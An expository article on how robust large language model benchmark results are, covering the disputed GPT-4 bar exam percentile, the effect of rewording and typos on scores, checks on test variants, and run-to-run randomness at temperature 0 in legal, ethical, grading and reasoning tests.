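# Robustness of large language model performance in law, ethics, education and reasoning

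## How a chatbot is tested and what robustness means

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers and researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items such as exam questions, court cases, moral dilemmas, student essays to mark, or problems in arithmetic and logic. The published result is usually one number, often the percentage of items the model got right. Robustness concerns whether the model's answers change when somebody rewords the items, lays them out differently or surrounds them with other text.

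### From exam paper to published score

Most American states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Examination. Half of its marks come from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), which has 200 multiple-choice questions. In a sample question published by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the MBE, a man sues a railroad after a train hit his car at an unguarded crossing. The main dispute is whether the train sounded its whistle. The railroad offers a witness who has lived nearby for fifteen years. She was not there that day, but she will testify that the train always whistles before the crossing. Candidates must decide whether her testimony is admissible. Under options A and B it is inadmissible, either because she did not witness the incident (A) or because habit evidence covers only persons (B). Under options C and D it is admissible, either as evidence of a routine practice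 (C) or as a summary of her sense impressions (D). The correct answer is C, because American evidence law allows an organization's routine practice as evidence of what it did on a particular occasion.

In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3.5 family, on questions of this type. They documented their work in enough detail for a reader to trace a single question through to the overall result.

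They bought a practice exam from the examiners, choosing one that the model was unlikely to have learned from. A different exam would have given different results. When Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) ran the same model on a newer practice exam in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, its best subject changed from Evidence to Real Property, though the two sets of figures also average over different prompts.

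Tests differ in the instructions they give the chatbot. Bommarito and Katz tried seven kinds of request, from "one letter only" to a ranking of all four options. Asking for the three best choices in order raised the score substantially, though the researchers could only speculate why. For the exams in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI put solved questions with explanations before each new question, a technique called few-shot prompting. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), by contrast, asks only for the letter.

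One product name can cover several versions of a model. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams, it used a version from March 1, 2023 for the multiple-choice questions and an unfinished version from a week earlier for the written answers, then combined the results into single exam scores.

A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, with 0 being the least random. Temperature hardly mattered here, with the best prompt giving an accuracy of 49.9% at temperature 0, 50.2% at 0.5 and 49.8% at 1. Testers can also score a model without having it write an answer. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) used software to compare the probabilities that each model gave to the four options and take the highest. This is often impossible because many commercial services hide the probabilities, as *Lessons from the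 Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out.

**Answer extraction.** A small program then had to find the letter in the text. In fewer than 1% of responses, the model wrote something like "My first choice is (D)" instead of following the template, and Bommarito and Katz added rules to recognize these answers. A stricter program would have marked them wrong, which is how answers in the wrong format are usually treated, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* instead sends unreadable answers to a second language model, called a model judge. Mistakes at this step can look like changes in the model's answer.

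The program graded each answer by comparing its letter with the official key. The model's first choice was correct on 50% of items. The right letter was among its first two choices on 71% of items and among its first three on 88%.

A model's average score depends on which runs are included and how they are averaged. Bommarito and Katz ran the whole exam 107 times with different prompts and settings, and their headline score of 50.3% came from the best combination. Katz and colleagues later advised readers to compare their own averages with the 42–46% in the earlier paper's tables. That difference came purely from the choice of which runs to publish. Biderman and colleagues report that the score on MMLU, a widely used general test covering 57 subjects, changes by several percentage points when it is averaged over subjects instead of over questions.

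### Robustness, accuracy and repeatability

The prompt is the whole text given to the model, and a variant is an altered version of it. An answer-preserving change, such as a typo in "whistle" or "locomotive" in place of "train", should leave the correct answer the same. An answer-changing change should alter it. For example, if the witness had moved in a week earlier and heard a single train, her evidence would hardly establish a routine, so C would no longer be right.

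Robustness means keeping the same answer when a question is changed in ways that should not affect the answer. A robustness score means little without the model's accuracy and its response to changes that should alter the answer. A program that always prints C is unaffected by paraphrasing, but it scores about 25% on a four-option test and still prints C when the witness's fifteen years are changed to a week. Shuffling the options would expose it, because "the same answer" then means the same option text, not the same letter. A real model can fail less obviously. If it chooses the same wrong option under twenty different wordings of the whistle question, it is perfectly robust on that item despite never answering correctly.

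Accuracy can in turn hide instability. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 70 right again after a paraphrase. These may be the same 70, or 30 answers may have gone from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, leaving only 40 right both times. Accuracy is unchanged in both cases, but in the second, 60 answers flipped. Researchers use the word "robustness" for the stability of both overall accuracy and individual answers. For example, *State of What Art?*, by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, applies it to a model's average performance over many paraphrases of the instructions.

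Repeatability, a separate property, is whether the model gives the same answer when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. Sampling involves chance, so some answers will differ, and the rate at which they differ is the baseline disagreement. If a model changes 8 answers in 100 when the prompt is unchanged and 10 in 100 after a paraphrase, the paraphrase accounts for very little of the change.

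GPT-4's bar exam results show that a model's average score can be stable across repeated runs but change with the prompt. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) ran the multiple-choice paper 50 times using the method of Katz and colleagues and got an average of 75.6%, compared with their 75.7%, although these averages don't show how many individual answers changed between runs. Martínez then tried two new prompts. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with a carefully formatted prompt that included worked examples, though the correct answers were the same under both. Part of this gap must come from the examples helping the model, so it doesn't measure fragility alone, but GPT-4 still had no single score even with chance averaged out. Compared with people who had passed the exam, the model was at the 48th percentile with the bare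 prompt and the 82nd with the elaborate one.

### What counts as a correct answer

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer and a way to recognize it. Recognizing one is hard because people can express the same idea in many different words, and the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Testers get around it by restricting the possible answers, having a model grade them, or paying people to grade them. The domain determines which of these methods testers can use and how much anyone should trust the results.

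Most legal work has no official answer key, unlike a law exam. Lawyers argue both sides of a case and appeal judges dissent, so a test built from past decisions treats one court's ruling as the correct answer even though another court might have ruled the opposite way. A low score on such a test may only mean that the model's answers match the dissent. Robustness is easier to judge than accuracy here, because a model that changes its answer when a question is paraphrased is unreliable whichever answer is right.

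Ethical questions, such as whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence to warn a relative, have no agreed answer key. Testers can compare the model's verdict with that of a survey majority or a particular moral theory, but they then measure agreement with that majority or theory. Without a key, they can still measure whether the verdict stays the same when they change details that should not matter, though they cannot score a changed verdict as a switch between right and wrong. Even this test requires a moral judgment about which details should not matter. Replacing a sister with a distant cousin changes the wording only slightly, but some people would say it matters.

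In education, the standard is a human marker's grade, usually given under a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Grades are on a scale, so a model can be off by a point rather than simply wrong, and competent human markers often differ by a point too. Examiners try to limit this disagreement. Martínez describes how American bar graders first mark 30 practice essays blind, ranking and then scoring them, until different graders give consistent marks. The rubric also determines which changes to an answer should affect its grade. For example, a spelling mistake in a history essay is answer-preserving unless the rubric gives marks for spelling.

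Reasoning problems have results that can be checked: anyone can check a sum, and a program can verify a formal proof step by step. This makes accuracy easiest to measure in reasoning, although test-makers do write ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which suggests that the 42% is a share of the fifty most suspicious questions, not of the whole test.

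### The exam reports of 2023 and what followed

The current interest in chatbot exam scores dates largely from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a table of exam results. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which OpenAI placed around the top 10% of test-takers; GPT-3.5 had scored 213, in the bottom 10%. Katz and colleagues, who ran the exam, reported a score of 297, well above the pass marks, which range from 260 to 273 by state. Reports from other professions were similar. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* found that GPT-4 passed all three German medical licensing exams with 85% of answers correct, while GPT-3.5 got 58% and passed one.

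The bar exam percentile soon came under attack. The examiners publish no percentiles, so the figure rested on a chart from the Illinois bar exam of February 2019. Most people who sit the February exam have already failed in July. In Illinois the pass rate was 43% in a recent February and 68% in July. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's standing against other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
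|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July test-takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a normal curve and infer the spread for the whole exam from New York pass rates. The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but its results give the 45th. Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called it conservative because they had set aside GPT-4's high essay scores and used pre-pandemic results. Neither reason addresses the repeat test-takers in the February group, and Martínez has the better argument on that point.

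Martínez also questioned the essay marks. Two of the paper's authors had assigned them without the official rubric or the graders' training, by comparing GPT-4's essays with sample answers whose scores were unknown. Martínez concedes that the marks would have to be very wrong to turn the pass into a fail. So GPT-4 passed, but the top-10% claim holds only against an unusually weak group of test-takers. The difference in rank arose after grading, when the score was converted into a percentile.

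Other researchers of the period found that the layout of a question alone could change a model's score. Biderman and colleagues gave small open models the same science questions in two common formats, one listing lettered options and one scoring each answer as a continuation of the question. Mistral-7B scored 72% with the letters and 50% without them, while Falcon-7B scored 26% with them, about the level of guessing, and 40% without. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks, tested 20 models, and found that both scores and rankings changed. On one task, GPT-3.5-Turbo came first under one wording and last under an equivalent one. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are little guide to how current models perform.

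Tests can also saturate as models improve. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023. Several models have since passed 90%, and according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers of newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where a test can no longer reliably separate the top models and their scores approach the highest level observed. The paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R, then computes an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

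That count depends heavily on one choice. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root to keep very large tests from dominating. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 items, the test is treated as having 100 items and gets an index of about 0.78, which is high saturation. With all 10,000 items counted, the index is practically zero. When they checked the effect of using the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed. It is safer to say that leading models score close together on many general tests than that half of those tests are saturated. Leading models have more room to improve in professional subjects. Stanford HAI reports scores between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Akhtar and colleagues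 also note that models with indistinguishable scores can differ in robustness.

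## Choosing changes and checking what they should do to the answer

A robustness test starts with a list of changes to the input and a decision about whether each one should change the correct answer. Testers should write these decisions down before they run the model. If they see the results first, they can excuse an unexpected answer by deciding that the change to the input mattered after all.

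### Why a test needs both kinds of change

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) took the practice of testing a program with pairs of related inputs from software engineering and applied it to language software in a method called CheckList. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, a program that rates reviews as positive or negative should give the same rating when the review mentions a different city. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should push the output in a particular direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make the rating more favorable. Both tests suit ethical questions because the tester compares two outputs with each other and doesn't need an answer key.

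Answer-changing variants are harder to produce. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, notes that it is difficult to give a general procedure for writing them along with their new correct answers. Probably for this reason, many robustness tests contain only answer-preserving changes, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect mark on them.

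Models sometimes keep answering the original question after it has been changed. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models 50 programming exercises and reversed a key word in each, for example from "max" to "min". They ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original exercise, so a program that passed had solved the wrong problem. The median pass rate was 46%. Some of the programs that failed were probably broken rather than correct for the changed exercise, since the models failed 8–15% of the exercises without a change. The prompts also still contained the original function name, so an exercise could ask for a minimum in a function named after a maximum, which might confuse a person too. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral placeholder, the pass rate was still 34%.

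A test can include both kinds of change with little extra work. *SCORE* (2026) uses both to test a system that answers questions about hazards in particular places. The system should give an equivalent answer when a question is reworded and a different answer when the hazard or place changes.

### The families of change

The table applies eight families of change to one invented exam item: "Dan took a stranger's bicycle from outside a shop, meaning to sell it. Is he guilty of theft? (A) Yes (B) No." The correct answer is yes.

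| Family | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "Dan took a strangers bicylce" | Stays yes |
| Paraphrase | "Has Dan committed theft?" | Stays yes |
| Option order and labels | "(A) No (B) Yes" | Stays yes, now under B |
| Instructions and output format | "Reply with one letter" becomes "Put your letter in brackets" | Stays yes |
| Irrelevant text | "The shop had opened in 1987." | Stays yes |
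| Narrator's viewpoint | "I took a stranger's bicycle" | Stays yes |
| Persuasive remarks | "My friends all say Dan did nothing wrong." | Stays yes |
| Altered material facts | "The owner had told Dan he could keep it." | Moves to no |

Each family includes many changes. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogs 68 that a program can make, including dropped apostrophes, British spellings, rewritten dates, curly quotation marks and invisible characters between letters. A person would barely notice most of them, but they can affect a language model because it processes text in chunks called tokens, and a small edit can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

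Some changes make an item easier or harder without changing the correct answer. Asking the model to explain its reasoning first lets it work through the problem, which can help much as worked examples helped GPT-4 on the bar exam. Shuffling the options, by contrast, changes the meaning of an option that reads "both A and B".

Testers usually make one change at a time so that they know which one changed the answer. Combinations need their own tests. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* that typos and simulated learner's English together usually lowered performance more than either did alone, but the combined loss was not reliably the sum of the two.

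### One example from each domain

In law, if a variant changes Dan's hometown from Ohio to Oregon, the answer should stay yes, because hometown has no bearing on theft. If the variant instead says that Dan mistook the bicycle for his own and rode it home, he had no intent to steal, so the answer should change to no. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds a legal test suite on this distinction. Its irrelevant facts include a defendant's wealth, and its material facts include intent and self-defense.

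For an ethical case, suppose Ana promised to drive a friend to the airport but went to the cinema instead. The verdict should not depend on whether the day was cloudy or sunny, but it should depend on the promise. If Ana had only said she might be free, most people would blame her less. A model that blames her more in that version has failed.

In education, a tester might start with a history essay on the causes of the First World War that earned 15 marks out of 20. Under a rubric that covers only argument and evidence, misspelling "alliance" throughout should leave the mark at 15. Deleting the paragraph on how the alliances spread the war removes one of the essay's arguments, so the mark should fall. If the rubric doesn't determine by how much, the tester needs a human marker to grade the shortened essay too.

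Reasoning problems are the simplest to check, because anyone can work out the answer after a change. A girl has five library books and borrows three more, so she has eight. She still has eight if one of the new books has a torn cover, but seven if she returns one. A model that answers "seven" to the torn-cover version has subtracted a book because of an irrelevant detail.

### Borderline cases

Whether an edit should change the answer depends on the question. Spelling is irrelevant to the history essay above, but a French exam may test it. Even there, it matters more in a dictation than in a question that checks only whether the student understood a passage. Dan's hometown matters if somebody sues him and the question is whether a federal court can hear the case, since that can depend on whether the two sides come from different states. The weather matters to Ana's promise if a blizzard made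 the drive dangerous.

Changes to a narrator's tone are especially doubtful. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to rewrite people's accounts of personal disputes. One instruction was to add a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", remove or replace any admission such as "I probably overreacted", and leave every event as it was. The narrator then no longer shows regret, and some people would judge an unrepentant person more harshly. If the tested model's verdict also becomes harsher, the tester can't simply call the change an error.

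Paraphrasing can change technical terms that should stay fixed. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) told a language model to replace words in MMLU questions with synonyms but keep specialist terminology. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, but the model changed it to "Ladder of necessities", which a psychology student might well not recognize. The tested models' accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points after the synonym changes and by 1.6 after changes to sentence structure. Lost terminology could account for part of that gap, so the 7.7-point drop probably overstates how sensitive the models are to ordinary rewording.

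Doubtful changes are best put in a separate group, with their results reported separately. Ismailov and Asanova did this with obscure terms. One exercise asked for the number of unbroken runs of non-space "characters" in a text, and a variant changed "characters" to "phonemes", which are units of sound. Every model wrote the same program as before. The models may have ignored the new word, or they may have sensibly inferred the intended meaning of a muddled question. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey of earlier work, reports that many edits that researchers had assumed to be answer-preserving either changed the correct answer or left human raters disagreeing about it. Variants that qualified people disagree about should be left out of a robustness score.

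### Making the variants

**Rule-based changes** are made by a program that, for example, adds typos, doubles the spaces or shuffles the options. This takes little work, and anyone with the program and its settings can reproduce the variants exactly. Tran argues that studies should share such programs, because "typos" may refer to different edits in different papers. But a rule-based program doesn't check whether an edit changes the meaning. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that splitting words in a phrase like "greater than" could change the logic of a question. They also kept their typo program from editing equations.

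The rules for typos should follow the way people type. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates wrong keys, extra keys, missing letters and swapped letters on the keyboards of different languages. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) compared neighboring-key errors with random ones. In one arithmetic problem, a neighboring-key error turned "paper" into "paoer", while a random letter gave "pazer". Across five fairly small models, neighboring-key errors lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and random ones by 3.6. The researchers suggest that neighboring-key errors did less harm because neighboring keys tend to carry letters that rarely occur together in English, so the result is less likely to look like part of another word.

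That difference is small, and the kind of error matters far more. When Hu and colleagues changed the same share of characters with each kind of error, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. People make all these errors, so a test built entirely from replaced letters will exaggerate how much ordinary typing errors reduce accuracy. The number of errors matters too. Accuracy barely changed until about one word in eight contained an error, then dropped steeply.

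**By template.** The tester writes a sentence with gaps and fills them with different names, places or numbers. In arithmetic, a formula can supply the correct answer for each version. Templates also work for persuasive remarks, since the same sentence can go into every item. However, templated questions often sound stilted. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a test of scientific data analysis, has a language model rewrite its templated questions as a scientist might ask them.

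It is safest to have people alter material facts in a court case or remove an argument from an essay by hand, because somebody has to work out the new answer. This is slow, and someone who changes a defendant's intent may also rewrite the surrounding sentences. If the model's answer then changes, either edit could be the cause.

A language model can produce thousands of fluent paraphrases from a short instruction. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked a model for five versions of each question that kept the meaning and avoided negations. Other researchers give the model less freedom. To change sentence structure, Kostić and colleagues first used a program to analyze the grammar and pick a suitable change. The program could choose to make an active sentence passive only if the sentence had a subject and a direct object and its main verb was not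 "have". The language model then rewrote the sentence. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used product reviews with negations added or removed. Its model returned only a list of phrases to swap, and a separate program made the swaps, so the rest of the review could not change.

A model's paraphrase can also make an item easier. Tran warns of this in the entry for free paraphrasing, and Romanou and colleagues saw scores rise on some paraphrased tests. They suggest that the rewriting model may replace unusual phrasing with standard English, or that the tested model may do better on text that a model wrote. A convoluted exam question paraphrased into two plain sentences has the same answer, but it no longer tests whether the model can follow convoluted prose. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) likewise found many cases where a model failed the original question and then answered a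 paraphrase correctly. To see whether a model's paraphrases have made the items easier, a tester can add some paraphrases written by people and compare the results.

### Checking the variants

Testers first need to define a valid variant. Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the text still contains everything needed to reach it. This allows stylistic changes that a stricter definition of "same meaning" would rule out.

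Two members of Liu's team compared each variant with its original and judged whether it kept the overall meaning and whether it kept the information needed for the task. A third settled disagreements. They judged that 88.3% of variants with light typos kept both, compared with 76.7% of those with moderate typos and 63.3% of those with severe ones. For variants imitating learners' English, the figure was between 60% and 73%, depending on the imitated learner's first language. GPT-5.2's accuracy on GSM8K's school word problems fell from 96.8% to 71.7% when the problems were rewritten to imitate an Arabic speaker's English. But many of the sampled rewrites had lost meaning or necessary information, so we can't tell from that drop how well the model copes with learners' English.

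Human checks also have weaknesses. In a separate sample, Liu and colleagues rated variants that combined learner's English with light typos, and 91.7% passed. Adding typos can't restore lost meaning, so the higher pass rate must come from the prompts sampled or the raters' judgment. Raters who see the original beside the variant may also overestimate how easy garbled text is to understand. A stricter check is to give someone only the variant and ask for the answer.

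Fluent writing is a poor sign that a paraphrase is accurate. *InfiniteScienceGym* includes a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Fluent | Same meaning as the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96% | 62% |

The largest of the three models did worst on meaning, so testers can't assume that a bigger model will write safer paraphrases.

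Model judges cost much less than human judges but can be very lenient. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests systems that pick out objects in images from written descriptions, found that judges often accepted paraphrases so abstract that they resembled riddles. It responded by giving the judge more detailed instructions, counting only the top score of 5 as valid, and filtering out paraphrases that had drifted too far from the original. In one of Tran's examples, the judge marked a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" as having the same meaning even though it begins "Why did the capital of France".

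It helps to test the judge on variants it should reject. Tran's judge rated the meaning as unchanged in 67% of the changes meant to preserve it and 15% of those that altered the content, so it could roughly tell the two groups apart, though the sample was only six input texts. Romanou and colleagues included deliberately bad paraphrases among those their human raters scored, which showed whether the raters were using the whole scale. For typos and other word-level edits, they compared a model judge with human experts. The experts agreed with the judge 94% of the time, and the judge accepted 99.8% of the variants.

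Using one model as both writer and judge is risky because it may misread a question the same way in both roles. Hu and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to turn written questions into speech-like ones and to check the results. The model approved between 73% and 94% of the rewrites, depending on the style. The researchers read 20 cases in which a model had answered the original correctly and the approved rewrite incorrectly, and found that the rewrite had changed the meaning in three of them. *Decodability Is Not Validity* accepts an edit only if two judges agree, and still calls this "a filter, not verified correctness".

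Even an imperfect filter can greatly change the measured drop in accuracy. The most damaging rewrite that Hu and colleagues tried compressed each spoken question into concise textbook language. Accuracy fell by 24% relative to the originals when they counted every rewrite, but by 15% when they counted only those that the judge had passed. Without this check, they would have attributed the rewriting model's mistakes to the tested models.

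When a variant is meant to change the answer, the rater has to confirm that the new answer is correct and that only the intended fact has changed. One way to do this is to give the original to one group of qualified people and the variant to another, without telling either group what was changed. If the two groups don't reach the two expected answers, the item is faulty, and the tester should fix or drop it before testing any model on it.

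## Separating real sensitivity from random variation and grading errors

Even when a variant is valid, a changed answer may have nothing to do with the new wording. The model might have answered differently if given the original prompt again, or it might have given the same answer in a form that the grading program did not recognize. Testers need to measure both effects before attributing the change to the wording.

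### Why answers vary at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a language model always outputs the most probable next token, so identical prompts should produce identical text. In practice they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. All 1,000 texts began with the same 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

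The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A model performs an enormous number of additions for every token. The differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which token is most probable when two are almost tied. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" was more probable than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%) and slightly less probable in another (46.64% to 46.65%). The model predicts each token from the text before it, so one changed word can lead to a different line of argument.

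Thinking Machines Lab traced the changing order to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Another common explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence, but when the lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was identical every time.

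The lab rewrote the routines so that the order stays fixed, and all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out the same. This made the system slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, an open program for running models. That helps testers who run a model on their own machines, but customers of a commercial service can use the method only if the provider offers it.

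Hardware and batch size can also change a model's score. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation in accuracy of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, equivalent to fewer than three of the 30 questions. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, its standard deviation was about 1 point. The variation on AIME disappeared when the researchers kept more digits in the model's calculations.

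Some services don't let testers choose temperature 0. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from medical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting.

### Measuring baseline disagreement

Two runs of every original prompt are enough for a first estimate of the baseline disagreement, which can be surprisingly high even for a fairly steady model. Suppose that a model gives one answer to a question 95% of the time and another answer 5% of the time. Two runs disagree if the first gives the common answer and the second the rare one, or the other way round:

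2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, or 9.5%.

A tester who runs each original and each paraphrase once would therefore see 9.5% of such answers flip even if the paraphrases had no effect.

More runs expose more random variation. If a model gives its usual answer to a question 95% of the time, the chance that 20 runs all give that answer is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A tester who calls a question unstable when any answer differs will call this one unstable 64% of the time with 20 runs, but 23% of the time with five. The proportion of "unstable" questions therefore isn't comparable between studies that used different numbers of runs. The expected disagreement between two runs doesn't depend on how many runs the tester made.

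Testers should compare answers rather than exact wording, because wording varies much more. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating a prompt at temperature 0 gave distinct texts in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Many such differences are harmless. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) had models write code 50 times from the same prompt while preserving a set of tests. Four leading models varied their wording but kept every test in every run. Under one setup, a smaller model, RNJ-1, produced the same text in 49 of its 50 runs, keeping 34 of the 73 tests. The first run after startup kept all 73, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a very unusual result.

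Repeats made close together may also understate the variation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found signs that groups of items shifted together within a run, probably because they shared server conditions. If a tester runs all the originals on Monday and all the variants on Tuesday, a change at the provider could look like an effect of the wording. It is safer to alternate originals and variants and to spread the repeats over several sessions.

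### Twenty answers to the same court case

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original decisions in training. The researchers then asked three leading models of the time which party should win, without varying the wording.

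Each model answered each question 20 times, with the temperature at 0 and every other available setting chosen to minimize randomness. The replies were long legal analyses, so the model was then asked to name the winner. A model was counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

| Model | Unstable questions | Possible baseline disagreement | Agreement with the court |
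|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 1.1–5.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 4.3–22.6% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 5.0–26.5% | 46.4% |

The third column is calculated from the paper's counts. Twenty runs make 190 possible pairs. If one answer differs from the other 19, 19 of those pairs disagree, and if the answers split ten to ten, 100 do. Two randomly chosen runs therefore disagree on an unstable question between 10% and 53% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions where only one or two answers differed from the rest, so their true figures are probably well below the top of the range. Gemini was unstable on half the questions, but two randomly chosen runs would have disagreed on far fewer.

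The models were mostly unstable on different questions. The correlations between their stability were low, from 0.12 to 0.18, although all three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated. A tester therefore can't measure baseline disagreement on one model and use it for another, or remove the problem by dropping a few difficult questions.

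A legal expert read pairs of replies in which the same model had picked opposite winners and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The replies differed in how much weight they gave each argument. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, a standard vague enough to support either result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose cases that had divided judges. Their rates therefore measure how often models switch winners when neither answer is clearly better, and probably overstate how often these models would change their answers to routine legal questions.

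They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. Its temperature was fixed at 1, yet it was unstable on only 28% of them (±12 points), a lower rate than GPT-4o's at temperature 0. Temperature alone is therefore a poor guide to which of two models is more stable.

### Newer repeat tests

Reasoning models can still vary a great deal. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to pick the better of two summaries of a news article. They ran the same prompts three times. They also compared two versions of the prompt that differed only in whether the model could declare a tie, and counted the cases where it picked a winner under both.

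| Model | Verdicts changed, identical prompts | Verdicts changed, different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6–2.6% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1–4.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | 11.2–12.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b (reasoning) | 12.0–14.9% | 16.7% |

Most of DeepSeek-V3.1's changes came from the prompt, while most of GPT-5-mini's would probably have happened anyway. Without the middle column, the two models would seem about equally sensitive to the prompt. Subtracting one column from the other gives only a rough estimate of the prompt's effect, because two random changes can cancel out.

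The two reasoning models varied more partly because the researchers could not remove the randomness from their output. GPT-5-mini's service offered no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b still sampled its words at random while reasoning. The summaries were also close in quality and nearly equal in length, so the models had little basis for choosing between them, as in the split court cases. The averages were much steadier than the individual verdicts. Zarei and colleagues measured how often each model changed its preferred summary when they swapped the order of the two. Across the three passes, that rate varied by no more than 5.7 percentage points for any model.

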